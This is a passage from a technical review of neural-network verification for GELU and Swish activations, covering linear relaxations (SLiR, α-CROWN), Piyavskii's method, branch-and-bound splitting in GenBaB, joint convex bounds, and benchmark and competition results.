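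These chords are not yet bounds, because the ordinary numerical routines that place them can be slightly wrong and because a chord lies below the curve where the curve bends downwards. In the second stage, SLiR computes a verified offset for each piece and shifts the piece up by enough to stay above the curve. It shifts a second copy down in the same way to get a lower envelope. Neighbouring pieces may no longer meet afterwards, but the bounds are still sound.

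During tuning, the program maximises over the upper envelope instead of the activation. If piece i is the line γᵢx + yᵢ, the quantity to maximise on it is

(γᵢ − m)·x + yᵢ

This is a straight line, so its maximum is at the right end of the piece if γᵢ > m and at the left end otherwise. One evaluation per piece is therefore enough. The resulting offset is sound for the original activation because the envelope lies above it, though the bound is slightly less tight.

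SLiR can use one pair of envelopes for a whole layer by building it over a range that includes the input intervals of all the layer's neurons. The number of time-consuming computations then depends on the number of pieces, not the number of neurons, which is 1,568 in the first hidden layer of the MNIST networks that Kern and colleagues tested.

### Piyavskii's method for the offsets

To get the verified offsets, SLiR bounds the largest or smallest value of f(x) − γx on each piece. It uses Piyavskii's 1972 method, which needs only sample values and a Lipschitz constant L. The function cannot change by more than L per unit of x, so between two neighbouring samples it stays above a line of slope −L from the left sample and a line of slope L from the right one. The two lines meet in a V, and the height of its tip is a sound lower bound on the function in that gap.

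On [−1, 0], GELU's endpoint values are −0.159 and 0. With the global constant L = 1.129, the tip is at −0.644, far below the true minimum of −0.170. But GELU's slope on this interval never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, and using L = 0.5 raises the tip to −0.329, at x ≈ −0.66. The method then evaluates GELU at that point and splits the gap there into two smaller gaps, each with its own V, which raises the lower bound to −0.249.

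The method always splits the gap with the lowest tip, and it stops when that tip is within a set tolerance of the function's actual value there. SLiR starts with 100 evenly spaced samples, uses a tolerance of 0.0001, and allows up to 1,000 splits. If it reaches that limit first, the lowest tip is still a sound bound.

Kern and colleagues made two changes to the basic method. One was to accept local Lipschitz constants, like the 0.5 in the example. The user supplies an upper limit on the function's steepness for each part of the domain, and the program uses the limit that applies to the current gap.

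SLiR's other change is to bound f alone and then subtract γx, which is known exactly. The standard approach treats f(x) − γx as a single function with the constant L + |γ|. For GELU with L = 1.129 and γ = 0.5, the standard lines have slopes −1.629 and 1.629. SLiR's have slopes −1.629 and 0.629, so the line from the right-hand sample falls much less steeply into the gap. Kern and colleagues prove that whenever γ is not zero, one of the two lines is strictly tighter and the other is unchanged.

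### Which slopes are worth trying

SLiR can turn any slope into a sound line, but many of these lines are useless. For GELU on [−3, 2], the upper line with slope ½ touches the graph only at the left endpoint. The chord passes through the same point and is lower everywhere else, so the line with slope ½ never gives a better output bound.

Kern and colleagues show that this pattern is general. If an upper line is steeper than the steepest part of the upper envelope, then a line with the envelope's maximum slope is also sound and lies below the steeper line everywhere except possibly at the left end. The mirrored result holds for upper lines with slopes below the envelope's minimum, and similar results hold for lower lines. SLiR therefore restricts each line to the range of slopes on its own envelope.

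For GELU on [−3, 2], the lower line can have slopes from −0.077 to 1.116, while the upper line can only have the chord's slope, 0.392. Shi and colleagues' relaxation allows the same lines. When the interval contains zero, SLiR and the movable tangent therefore search the same set of lines, apart from SLiR's small approximation error. Any difference in their results on such neurons must come from that error, the starting slopes or the search procedure.

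SLiR estimates the slope range from the convex hull of sample points on the curve. An error in the range cannot make a line unsound, because the program computes the offset for whatever slope it uses. The intervals can narrow during tuning, so the program recomputes the hull for each neuron at every step.

The width of the range varies a lot between neurons and activations. For LogLog, 1 − exp(−exp(x)), Kern and colleagues show an interval where one line's slope can only lie between 0.0571 and 0.1248. A step that is modest for GELU would cross this whole range. SLiR therefore adjusts a number θ, which can take any value, and converts it to a slope with the sigmoid:

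slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ)

The slope can never leave its range, and the same change in θ has a smaller effect when the range is narrow.

On a CIFAR network with the AtanSq activation, adjusting the slopes directly and without limits made the bounds much worse after the first step. The hull limits greatly reduced this problem, but the search was still sensitive to the step size. When the sigmoid was used along with the hull limits, the bounds improved consistently, even with larger steps.

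The paper converts a starting slope back to θ using log(p), where p is the slope's relative position in its range, but the correct formula is θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The printed formula would move a slope from the middle of its range to a third of the way up. The lines would still be sound, but tuning would not start from the slope found by the initial search.

### Starting slopes

Before tuning, SLiR runs 100 steps of gradient descent to find slopes that make the area between the lines small at each neuron. For GELU and Swish, a program could skip this search and take the minimum-area lines from the convex hull.

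On lopsided intervals, a poor starting tangent can make the area much larger than necessary. For GELU on [−8, 2], the smallest possible area is 10.95, with the tangent at the left tie point, about −0.81. Starting with the tangent at 0 instead gives an area of 24.8.

In an appendix, Kern and colleagues compare SLiR's initial lines with those of α-CROWN, whose GELU relaxation was derived by hand. On several intervals, α-CROWN's initial lines for GELU enclose a larger area than SLiR's. For tanh, the areas on one interval are 7.48 for α-CROWN and 4.54 for SLiR. These are selected failure cases, so they don't show how often α-CROWN's initial lines are poor. They are consistent with the benchmark results, where SLiR certified more images than α-CROWN with GELU even before tuning.

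### How much each part of SLiR contributes

Kern and colleagues tested simpler versions of SLiR on the MNIST networks from the earlier comparisons, with the same perturbation size. Every version ran 20 tuning steps for each lower and upper output bound. The table gives the number of images certified after tuning and the total time for the GELU network. LiSHT is the activation x·tanh(x).

| Version | GELU | Swish | LiSHT | LogLog | Time, GELU |
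|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLiR | 75 | 76 | 86 | 32 | 5,095 s |
| Standard Piyavskii method | 74 | 76 | 86 | 31 | 5,439 s |
| Only the improved treatment of γx | 74 | 77 | 86 | 32 | 5,822 s |
| Only local Lipschitz constants | 74 | 76 | 86 | 32 | 5,617 s |
| Slopes limited by the derivative, not the hull | 74 | 76 | 79 | 25 | 3,389 s |
| Slopes adjusted directly, no sigmoid | 74 | 76 | 86 | 24 | 5,727 s |

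For GELU and Swish, none of the changes makes a clear difference. The full version certifies one more image than each simpler version for GELU, but one fewer than one of the simpler versions for Swish. The improvements to Piyavskii's method narrow the output bounds on average, but rarely by enough to certify another image.

The hull limits matter much more for LiSHT and LogLog. Replacing them with the looser range between the smallest and largest derivative on the interval reduces the number of verified images by seven for each. A likely reason is that the looser rule allows many more slopes. When the interval contains zero, LiSHT's upper envelope is a chord, so only one upper slope is worth using, but the looser rule allows any slope in the derivative's range, which runs from about −1.2 to 1.2 on a wide interval. GELU's derivative covers a range only about half as wide. For LogLog, dropping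 the sigmoid has a slightly larger effect, with eight fewer images verified, which fits the narrow slope ranges that Kern and colleagues describe.

Someone who only needs GELU or Swish could reasonably use the looser slope limits. The program then verifies one fewer image for GELU and the same number for Swish. Its running time falls by about a third for GELU and a quarter for Swish because it no longer computes hulls.

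Tuning itself also adds little on these two networks. With GELU, the full version certified 72 images before tuning and 75 after, while the total time rose from 490 to 5,095 seconds. With Swish, it certified 76 both before and after, and the time rose from 437 to 5,259 seconds.

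## What can be done when one pair of lines is too loose?

When the best-tuned pair of lines can't prove a property, a verifier can split a neuron's input interval and draw new lines on each part. It can also bound several neurons together, which excludes combinations of outputs that no input produces. For GELU, the evidence for splitting is much stronger, because the main tests of joint bounds used other activations.

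### Splitting an interval

The ReLU network with two hidden neurons shows what a split can do. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1,  y = 2h₁ − h₂

The true maximum of y is 0, but no choice of slopes gives an upper bound below 2. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the interval of z₁ at 0 and bounding y separately on each part. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly z₁, and the lower line h₂ ≥ z₂ gives y ≤ 2z₁ − z₂ = x₂ − 1, which is at most 0. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and the lower line h₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 0. Every input belongs to one of the two parts, so this single split lowers the bound from 2 to the exact maximum of 0.

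Branch-and-bound keeps splitting the problem until every part has a proof or time runs out. It suits ReLU because the function is exactly linear on each side of 0, so splitting every neuron once at 0 leaves nothing to relax. GELU and Swish are curved on every interval, so each part still needs two lines with a gap between them.

With GELU in the same network, tuned lines give y ≤ 1.909. After a cut at z₁ = 0, the first neuron's upper line is the chord 0.977z₁ on [0, 2] and the chord 0.023z₁ on [−2, 0]. In the part with z₁ ≥ 0, a tangent of slope 0.977 for the second neuron gives

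y ≤ 1.955z₁ − 0.977z₂ + 0.154 ≈ 0.977(x₂ − 1) + 0.154

which is at most 0.154. The other part gives 0.139. The true maximum is still 0, so one cut removes more than 90 per cent of the error. Further cuts would tighten the bound, but y ≤ 0 holds with no margin, and the program may never prove it.

Cutting the second neuron instead does not improve the bound, wherever the cut is. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, both weighted sums are 0. The first neuron's chord still has height 0.9545 there, and no sound lower line for the second neuron can be above GELU(0) = 0. The part that contains z₂ = 0 therefore has a bound of at least 2 × 0.9545 = 1.909, the same as before the cut. A program that keeps cutting such neurons doubles its work at each step without improving the bound.

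### The minimum is not the best place to cut

For ReLU, the only sensible cut is at 0, but a GELU neuron has no equally obvious point. The minimum is one candidate, because GELU is monotonic on each side of it. The table shows the area left between the best lines on [−3, 2] after different cuts.

| Cut | Area, left part | Area, right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.65 |
| At the minimum, −0.752 | 0.077 | 1.195 | 1.272 |
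| At the midpoint, −0.5 | 0.094 | 0.800 | 0.894 |
| At −0.1 | 0.265 | 0.350 | 0.615 |
| At 0 | 0.354 | 0.272 | 0.626 |

Cutting at the minimum leaves twice as much area between the lines as cutting at 0. Monotonic pieces would make the endpoint rule safe, but the pieces don't need to be monotonic for straight-line bounds. The gap between the lines comes from curvature, and GELU bends most sharply at 0, where its second derivative is about 0.798. After a cut at the minimum, the right piece, [−0.752, 2], still contains this bend.

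The best cut for this interval is at about −0.09, but cutting at 0 is only about 2 per cent worse.

On lopsided intervals, cutting at the midpoint can be much worse than cutting elsewhere. On [−8, 2], the lines enclose an area of 10.95 before any cut. Cutting at the midpoint, −3, reduces this to about 5.66, nearly all of it on [−3, 2] because GELU is almost flat further left. Cutting at 0 instead reduces the area to about 1.03.

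Later cuts bring smaller gains. On a short interval of width w, the area between the chord and the midpoint tangent is roughly |f″|w³/8. Halving the interval gives two areas that are each an eighth as large, so the total falls to about a quarter. Cutting [0, 2] again at 1, for example, reduces its area from 0.272 to about 0.079.

The area criterion does not depend on the property being verified, whether it is used to choose lines or cuts, so the cut that leaves the least area may not tighten the output bound at all.

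### How GenBaB chooses its cuts

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, starts with ordinary bound propagation. If the resulting bounds don't prove the property, it puts the problem into a pool. It then takes a problem out, picks a neuron and a point at which to cut its input range, and bounds both parts. It discards a part if its bound proves the property and returns it to the pool otherwise. The property holds if the pool becomes empty. A graphics processor handles many parts at once.

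The program prepares the cuts in advance. For each interval in a grid between −5 and 5, it tries cuts spaced 0.01 apart and stores the one that leaves the least total area between the lines. This takes 82 seconds for a GELU network, and the table occupies about 4 megabytes. During verification, the program looks up the stored interval closest to the neuron's interval. If the stored cut is unusable, for instance if it lies outside the neuron's interval, the program cuts at the midpoint instead.

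A table for the SiLU would also work for Swish with any β > 0, by the scaling rule for β. The program could look up the interval [βl, βu] and divide the cut by β.

Choosing the neuron is harder, because a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the result. For each candidate, it draws new lines for the two parts and inserts them into the stored calculation. This gives a linear bound on the network's output in terms of the weighted sums at that neuron's layer. GenBaB replaces each weighted sum with a linear bound saved from the first run, which is in terms of the network's inputs. This avoids passing the output bound back through all the earlier layers. The closed form for a box then gives the estimate.

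Shi and colleagues call this shortcut BBPS. The older heuristic BaBSR, designed for ReLU networks, stops the backward pass just before the candidate neuron and drops the remaining linear terms, so its estimates are cruder.

BBPS can still underestimate how much a cut helps, because it keeps the lines of neurons elsewhere in the network. In the two-neuron GELU example, if the second neuron keeps its tuned lower line, ½z₂, the estimated bound for the part with z₁ ≥ 0 is still 1.909 after the cut at z₁ = 0. It drops to 0.154 only when the verifier retunes that line.

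After a cut, GenBaB updates the interval of the neuron it has split. It keeps the old intervals for all other neurons, which saves time but leaves some of them wider than necessary.

The program also has to use the cut itself, because the closed form takes the maximum over the whole input box. Suppose the backward pass gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ in the part where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The bound is at most 0 in this part, but its maximum over the box is 2. Since −z₁ is never negative in this part, adding −λz₁ to the upper bound keeps it sound for any λ ≥ 0. With λ = 1, the bound becomes y ≤ 0. GenBaB takes this use of multipliers from β-CROWN, a 2021 method for ReLU networks.

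### Results on GELU networks

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected GELU networks on CIFAR images, with four layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons. They used adversarial training, which shows the network images that an attack has altered. The property to verify was that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the predicted class. For each network, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those on which an attack succeeded, then kept 100 of the rest. GenBaB had 300 seconds for each image. The table gives the number of images verified.

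| Method | 4 × 100 | 4 × 200 | 4 × 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lines, no splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
| Midpoint cuts, BaBSR | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| Midpoint cuts, BBPS | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| Full GenBaB (BBPS and stored cuts) | 82 | 65 | 39 |

GenBaB nearly doubled the number of verified images on the two smaller networks. On the largest one, the simplest version of GenBaB verified as many images as the full version, so all of the gain there came from splitting itself.

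The stored cuts added eight, six and three images, but never more than one on six sigmoid and tanh networks in the same experiment. A plausible explanation is that GELU's curvature is concentrated near 0, so a midpoint cut on a lopsided interval can miss almost all of it.

These counts compare methods on hard images, so they don't measure the share of all images that each method can certify. Some of the remaining images may have misclassified neighbours that the attack didn't find.

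Splitting also helped on a larger architecture, raising the number of verified images from 24 to 74 on a GELU version of ResNet, an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers. It helped less with larger perturbations. On the network with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB verified 65 images instead of 39 at 2/255, but only 35 instead of 34 at 8/255. Larger perturbations widen the neurons' intervals, so more neurons need splitting.

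Shi and colleagues did not test Swish. Their Vision Transformers used ReLU instead of GELU, so the large gains on those models aren't evidence for GELU or Swish. GenBaB handles sigmoids and products of two variables, so it could treat Swish as x·σ(βx) without a dedicated rule. The dependency problem would make the initial bounds loose, but it would shrink as the intervals got shorter.

### Why the exact hull of every neuron still leaves a gap

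A verifier that uses the exact convex hull of every neuron can still get a loose bound, because it treats each neuron separately. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Take two GELU neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Each weighted sum ranges over [−2, 2], where the upper envelope of GELU is the chord z/2 + 0.9545. Adding the two chords gives

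h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.909

This allows both neurons to be far above the curve at once. But z₁ and z₂ can't both be large, because |z₁| + |z₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds 2. On [−2, 2], GELU is at most z/2 + 0.47725|z|. Adding this for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.9545

The joint inequality halves the constant. No combination of bounds on the separate neurons implies it.

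Even the tightest joint convex bounds can leave a gap. The sums at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 1.9545 and −0.0455, so every convex region that contains the graph must also contain their midpoint, a sum of 0.9545 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The actual sum there is 0, and it never exceeds 0.683 when x₁ = 0. Splitting can close this gap because the verifier no longer has to cover the whole graph with one convex region.

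### PRIMA and WraAct

A joint bound on k neurons describes a region in 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. *PRIMA* (2021) describes an earlier method for ReLU that computes the exact hull for each small group of neurons, which limits the size and number of groups it can process. PRIMA breaks each hull computation into lower-dimensional problems and solves them approximately. It supports ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and MaxPool, which outputs the largest of its inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, it does not support GELU.

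Before computing a joint bound, Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *WraAct*, use linear constraints to reduce the activation to functions made of two straight pieces, whose joint hulls are easier to approximate. Their longer guide, also titled *WraAct*, describes how the program divides the inputs into regions where the activation resembles either an S-curve or a ReLU. The program bounds the activation in each region with a method suited to its shape, then combines the results into one set of linear inequalities.

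*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma et al., 2025) reports that WraAct builds its constraints about 400 times faster than SBLM+PDDM, an earlier method for joint bounds, and produces half as many. On a benchmark of 100 samples, WraAct verified more than 40, while single-neuron bounds verified fewer than 10. It also verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. According to the abstract, WraAct can verify one sample on a ResNet with 22,000 neurons within a minute.

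It is unclear how well WraAct covers GELU. Ma and colleagues list GELU as a supported activation, but the longer guide lists only ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, MaxPool, ELU and leaky ReLU. The speed comparison covers sigmoid, tanh, MaxPool and what they call related cases. A blog post about the software library, *Wraact*, lists seven core types, which don't include GELU or Swish. None of these descriptions gives a result for either function.

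The blog post also wrongly claims that the convex hull of points sampled from a function's graph always gives a sound bound. A curved function can pass outside the hull between two samples, as GELU did in the LinSyn example. More samples reduce the error but don't remove it, and a test with random points can miss it. The library also computes tangent lines for S-shaped functions, so the post's mistake does not prove that the library's constraints are unsound.

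In principle, a verifier could reuse joint constraints from ReLU, because GELU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.1701 below it. Suppose a weighted sum of ReLU outputs is at most some linear function of the inputs. Replacing ReLU with GELU can't raise the terms with positive weights, and it raises each term with a negative weight by at most 0.1701 times the size of that weight. Adding these maximum increases to the right-hand side keeps the inequality sound. For SiLU, the constant is 0.279.

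In the two-neuron GELU example, the ReLU inequality is h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. It also holds unchanged for GELU because both weights are positive, and it is only 0.0455 looser than GELU's own joint inequality. The conversion is less useful on short intervals near 0, where 0.1701 can be larger than the gap between GELU's own lines.

*Support Triangle Machine* (2025) lifts single-neuron bounds into joint ones. This method could suit GELU and Swish, whose single-neuron hulls are already known, if the lifting step works for them.

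### Bounding the activation together with its weighted sum

A single neuron's bound can also be loose because it depends only on the weighted sum, not on the individual inputs. Consider SiLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, −1), the weighted sum and the output are both 0, but the chord over [−2, 2] allows an output of 0.762. A concave envelope in terms of x₁ and x₂ gives 0 there, because a corner of the input box is not an average of other points in the box.

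*Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) gives a recursive formula for such envelopes. For a neuron with n inputs, the formula needs at most n one-dimensional envelopes. It requires that, on every interval, the activation's upper envelope be a straight line from the left end followed by the curve, where either piece may be missing. Convex functions meet this condition, as do S-shaped functions, which are first convex and then concave.

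Carrasco and Muñoz include the SiLU in their list of suitable activations and describe it as concave and then convex, so that reflecting it would make it S-shaped. But the SiLU becomes concave again at about 2.3994. On [−10, −2], its upper envelope is the curve followed by a line, while on [2, 10] it is a line followed by the curve. Reflection reverses both orders, so one interval violates the condition with or without reflection. GELU is not on their list but has the same problem.

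The formula still works for a neuron whose interval contains at most one inflection point, because the envelope doesn't depend on the curve outside the interval. On [−2, 2], it works for SiLU, which is convex there, but not for GELU, which has both of its inflection points in that interval. The paper is theoretical and includes no verification experiments.

### What the two remedies cost

Splitting can require a huge number of bound computations. Cutting 20 neurons once each can create 2²⁰ parts, more than a million. In practice, the program discards many parts early, and it can stop at any time. Even so, because the number of parts grows so quickly, splitting can handle a few loose neurons but not hundreds.

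Joint constraints take extra computation to choose the groups of neurons and compute their hulls, but they do not multiply the number of problems to solve. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so a verifier can use only a small selection of them. It also needs a linear-programming solver or extra multipliers to apply the constraints, because ordinary backward propagation can't use them.

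In the ReLU network with two hidden neurons, the convex envelope of the first neuron in terms of x₁ and x₂ gives h₁ ≤ 1 + min(x₁, x₂). Using this tighter bound in a linear program lowers the bound on y from 2 to 4/3 without creating subproblems. Splitting the first neuron instead creates two subproblems and gives the exact answer, 0.

On real networks, Shi and colleagues compared their results with PRIMA's published figures for eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Each network was tested on 100 images, and the totals over all eight were:

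| Method | Verified, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| PRIMA, joint constraints | 444 |
| α,β-CROWN, tuned lines without splitting | 553 |
| GenBaB, tuned lines with splitting | 585 |

Even without splitting, tuned single-neuron lines did better than PRIMA on all eight networks. Joint constraints may still be useful, because a verifier could combine them with tuned lines. Ferrari and colleagues combined joint constraints with branch-and-bound for ReLU networks in 2021. A similar combination for GELU and Swish would first need joint constraints tested on these functions.

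## How well do current verifiers handle networks with GELU and Swish?

Current verifiers can certify most test images on small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. On somewhat larger networks that classify colour photographs, they certify only about a third of the images that might be robust. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles GELU much better than Swish. Verified transformers are still tiny, and those in the field's yearly competition probably use neither GELU nor Swish.

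### One comparison on the same images

Kern and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in 2026. They reused Paulsen and Wang's MNIST and CIFAR networks, with the same 100 images and perturbation sizes (8/255 and 1/255), and ran PGD, a gradient-based attack, on every image that the network classified correctly. No sound verifier can certify an image if PGD finds a misclassified input within the allowed perturbation, so the number of images on which PGD fails is an upper bound on how many any sound verifier can certify.

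The table gives the number of certified images and the total running time. SOL's counts come from its own paper, so they have no comparable times.

| Method | GELU, MNIST | Swish, MNIST | GELU, CIFAR | Swish, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from the attack | 92 | 86 | 60 | 61 |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | 20 | 24 |
| LinSyn | 72, 1,345 s | 76, 1,338 s | 20, 1,803 s | 23, 1,747 s |
| Example-guided synthesis | 70, 183 s | 74, 115 s | 19, 263 s | 23, 182 s |
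| α-CROWN, before tuning | 64, 7 s | 34, 10 s | 11, 14 s | 2, 15 s |
| α-CROWN, after tuning | 70, 3,488 s | 47, 3,959 s | 14, 19,465 s | 5, 16,339 s |
| SLiR, before tuning | 72, 647 s | 76, 567 s | 20, 466 s | 23, 434 s |
| SLiR, after tuning | 75, 5,794 s | 76, 5,860 s | 21, 17,880 s | 23, 18,372 s |

The best methods certify 82 per cent of the ceiling for GELU and 88 per cent for Swish on MNIST, and 35 and 39 per cent on CIFAR. As in GenBaB's tests, some of the remaining images may not be robust, because an attack can miss misclassified neighbours.

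For Swish on MNIST, SOL, LinSyn and SLiR all certify 76 images, although they find their lines in different ways. SLiR certifies 76 before tuning and no more after it. Twenty tuning steps may not find the best slopes, but the lack of any gain suggests that the other ten images below the ceiling need splitting or joint bounds, if they are robust at all.

Tuning also does little on CIFAR. In SLiR it adds one image for GELU and none for Swish, and in α-CROWN it adds three for each. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input intervals may be narrower in the CIFAR networks, which would leave fewer useful slopes to choose from.

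None of these runs used branch-and-bound, so they compare bounding lines, not complete verifiers. α,β-CROWN with splitting might certify more of the same images.

### Does SLiR have better lines for GELU?

For GELU on MNIST, SLiR certifies 72 images before tuning, while α-CROWN certifies 70 after tuning. This is surprising because both methods can choose from almost the same lines when a neuron's interval contains zero. Kern and colleagues point to α-CROWN's starting lines as the reason, because they enclose too much area on some intervals.

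*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* suggests that the starting lines may not matter much. Its verifier uses a different GELU relaxation, with one movable tangent point for the lower line and two for the upper line. Its bounds were significantly tighter than α-CROWN's before tuning, but the difference was minimal afterward.

The two findings are compatible if 20 steps were too few for α-CROWN to recover from a poor start on Kern and colleagues' networks. Running α-CROWN from SLiR's starting lines would test this. The evidence for SLiR's advantage on GELU is five images on one network and seven on another, which is suggestive but weak.

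### What the running times show

Kern and colleagues describe SLiR as only 1.4 to 1.9 times slower than α-CROWN on most of the MNIST networks. This range matches the total times after tuning, when SLiR takes 1.7 times as long for GELU and 1.5 times as long for Swish. Before tuning, SLiR takes almost 100 times as long as α-CROWN for GELU, because it has to build its piecewise linear envelopes and search for starting slopes.

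Small differences in the times mean little, since the same version of SLiR took 5,794 seconds on the GELU network for MNIST in the table but 5,095 seconds in a separate experiment. LinSyn's times are even less reliable because Kern and colleagues had to replace one of its software libraries to run it. All runs used four processor cores and no graphics processor, although α-CROWN's implementation can use one.

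There is little reason to tune the lines for Swish networks like these. Example-guided synthesis certifies 74 MNIST images in about two minutes, not counting hours of preparation, and SLiR without tuning certifies 76 in under ten minutes.

### Why α-CROWN does worse on Swish

α-CROWN certifies 47 images on the Swish network for MNIST and 5 on the one for CIFAR, compared with SLiR's 76 and 23. The most likely reason is that α-CROWN breaks Swish into a sigmoid and a product. Kern and colleagues state that α-CROWN has a custom relaxation for GELU and decomposes some other functions, but they don't say which approach it uses for Swish.

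The counts suggest that α-CROWN decomposes Swish in the new comparison. When Paulsen and Wang tested AutoLiRPA, the library behind α-CROWN, it decomposed Swish and certified 34 per cent of the correctly classified MNIST images and 3 per cent of the CIFAR images. In the new comparison, α-CROWN before tuning certifies 34 MNIST images and 2 CIFAR images, the latter again 3 per cent of the about 65 that are correctly classified. For GELU, the MNIST result rose from 1 per cent to 64 images after Shi and colleagues added a dedicated relaxation.

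A short calculation shows what decomposition loses. Take the SiLU on [−2, 2] and write s for σ(x), which lies between 0.119 and 0.881. A verifier that treats x and s as separate variables has two lower bounds on their product:

x·s ≥ 2s + 0.881x − 1.762

x·s ≥ −2s + 0.119x + 0.238

Averaging them cancels s and gives

x·σ(x) ≥ x/2 − 0.762

But x/2 is a sound lower line for the SiLU, and the line from the decomposition lies 0.762 below it everywhere. No other mixture of the two bounds is higher at x = 0, whatever line the verifier uses for the sigmoid, so tuning can never recover x/2.

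Decomposition does not loosen the upper bound on this interval, because the corresponding average of the two upper bounds is x/2 + 0.762, which is the chord. Decomposition therefore doubles the smallest possible area between the lines, from 3.05 to 6.09, and all of the extra area lies below the curve.

SLiR is unlikely to simply have a better search, because α-CROWN does about as well on sigmoid and tanh, which it bounds directly. On two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, α-CROWN certifies 33 images with sigmoid and 20 with tanh after tuning, while SLiR certifies 33 and 21 using its exact formulas.

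Other activations that contain a product show the same weakness as Swish, often more severely. For LiSHT, x·tanh(x), α-CROWN certifies 9 MNIST images and SLiR certifies 86. For Mish, the counts are 6 and 66. α-CROWN also takes more than four times as long on Mish as on Swish, because breaking Mish into many operations makes the network deeper. It takes only slightly longer on Swish than on GELU, so decomposing Swish loosens the bounds but adds little time.

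The problem should be easy to fix, because α-CROWN already has a movable tangent for GELU, and SiLU has the same sequence of concave and convex pieces. Adapting the relaxation to SiLU mainly requires changing the inflection points and the minimiser. The scaling rule then extends the relaxation to Swish with any β > 0.

### The headline factor of 7.8

Kern and colleagues report in their abstract that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times more properties than state-of-the-art methods. This factor matches their result for LiSHT on MNIST, where SLiR certifies 86 images and the next best method, example-guided synthesis, certifies 11.

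Such a gain is unlikely for GELU or Swish. For GELU, SLiR certifies 1.03 times as many images as the best other method on MNIST and 1.05 times as many on CIFAR. For Swish, it ties with the best other method on MNIST and certifies one image fewer than SOL on CIFAR. The gain over α-CROWN alone is larger for Swish, at 1.6 times on MNIST and 4.6 times on CIFAR, but much simpler methods achieve almost the same gain.

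### Which tools support the two functions?

α,β-CROWN is the only major verifier with clear published evidence of a dedicated GELU relaxation. Most other tools describe their support in general terms. The table follows the teams' own descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to which they submitted their tools by mid-July 2025. The entries for GELU and Swish in α,β-CROWN rest on the evidence above.

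| Tool | Main method | Nonlinear functions in its description | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, with auto_LiRPA | Tuned lines and branch-and-bound | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions, pooling | Dedicated relaxation | Probably decomposed |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | Not named | Not named |
| CORA | Zonotopes | None named | Not named | Not named |
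| NNV | Star sets | None named | Not named | Not named |

These lists give only examples. Even α,β-CROWN's own description omits GELU, so another tool may support GELU without listing it. PyRAT's team, for instance, writes that the tool handles transformers and several nonlinear activations.

Two older tools, Marabou and ERAN, did not take part in 2025. The Marabou team contributed a benchmark, but its networks use ReLU and sigmoid. ERAN includes PRIMA, which, according to Shi and colleagues, does not support GELU.

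Zonotopes can be used with GELU. A zonotope is the region produced by applying an affine map to a box. To pass one through an activation, a verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines. For GELU on [−3, 2], the chord and the tangent parallel to it enclose an area of about 5.89, which is 4 per cent more than the smallest area possible with any two lines, parallel or not. A team could therefore add GELU to a zonotope-based tool with little loss of tightness, at least on intervals like this one. NNV's star sets are more flexible because they can include further linear constraints.

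How a tool treats Swish can also depend on the network file. The competition uses ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks. An ONNX file can store Swish as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication. A verifier has to recognise this pattern before it can apply a dedicated relaxation, and even a tool that supports Swish could fail to recognise it.

Users can check a tool with the one-neuron network from earlier, where x lies in [−2, 1]. If the tool reports the false claim GELU(x) + 0.1 > 0 as verified, it is unsound. If it can't prove GELU(x) + 0.2 > 0, its bounds are loose, probably because it multiplies intervals or decomposes the function. For SiLU on the same interval, the corresponding constants are 0.25 and 0.3, because the minimum is −0.2785. Splitting could hide loose initial bounds, so the test is best run with it turned off.

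### GELU and Swish in the verification competition

The competition provides almost no evidence about either function. Its 2025 edition scored 25 benchmarks. The overview of the benchmark networks lists ReLU or leaky ReLU for 22 benchmarks and never mentions GELU or Swish. Of the other three, one contains traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function, and two, ViT and cGAN, include Vision Transformers, which usually contain GELU.

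The ViT benchmark probably contains ReLU rather than GELU or Swish, because the α,β-CROWN team based it on the GenBaB work, in which Shi and colleagues used ReLU in their Vision Transformers. cGAN, a set of networks that generate and check images of vehicles, includes a transformer whose activation function remains unclear.

The names of some benchmarks can wrongly suggest that the verified network uses GELU or Swish. The competition's Yolo benchmark is a reduced YOLOv2 with ReLU and sigmoid, although some later YOLO models use Swish or a variant of it. The safeNLP benchmark uses a version of BERT, a language model with GELU, only to convert sentences into lists of numbers before verification starts. The verified network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, so the proof does not cover the language model.

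A high score in the competition therefore doesn't show that a tool can handle GELU or Swish. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2025 with 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points. The scoring is also relative, so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points even if it leaves many instances unsolved.

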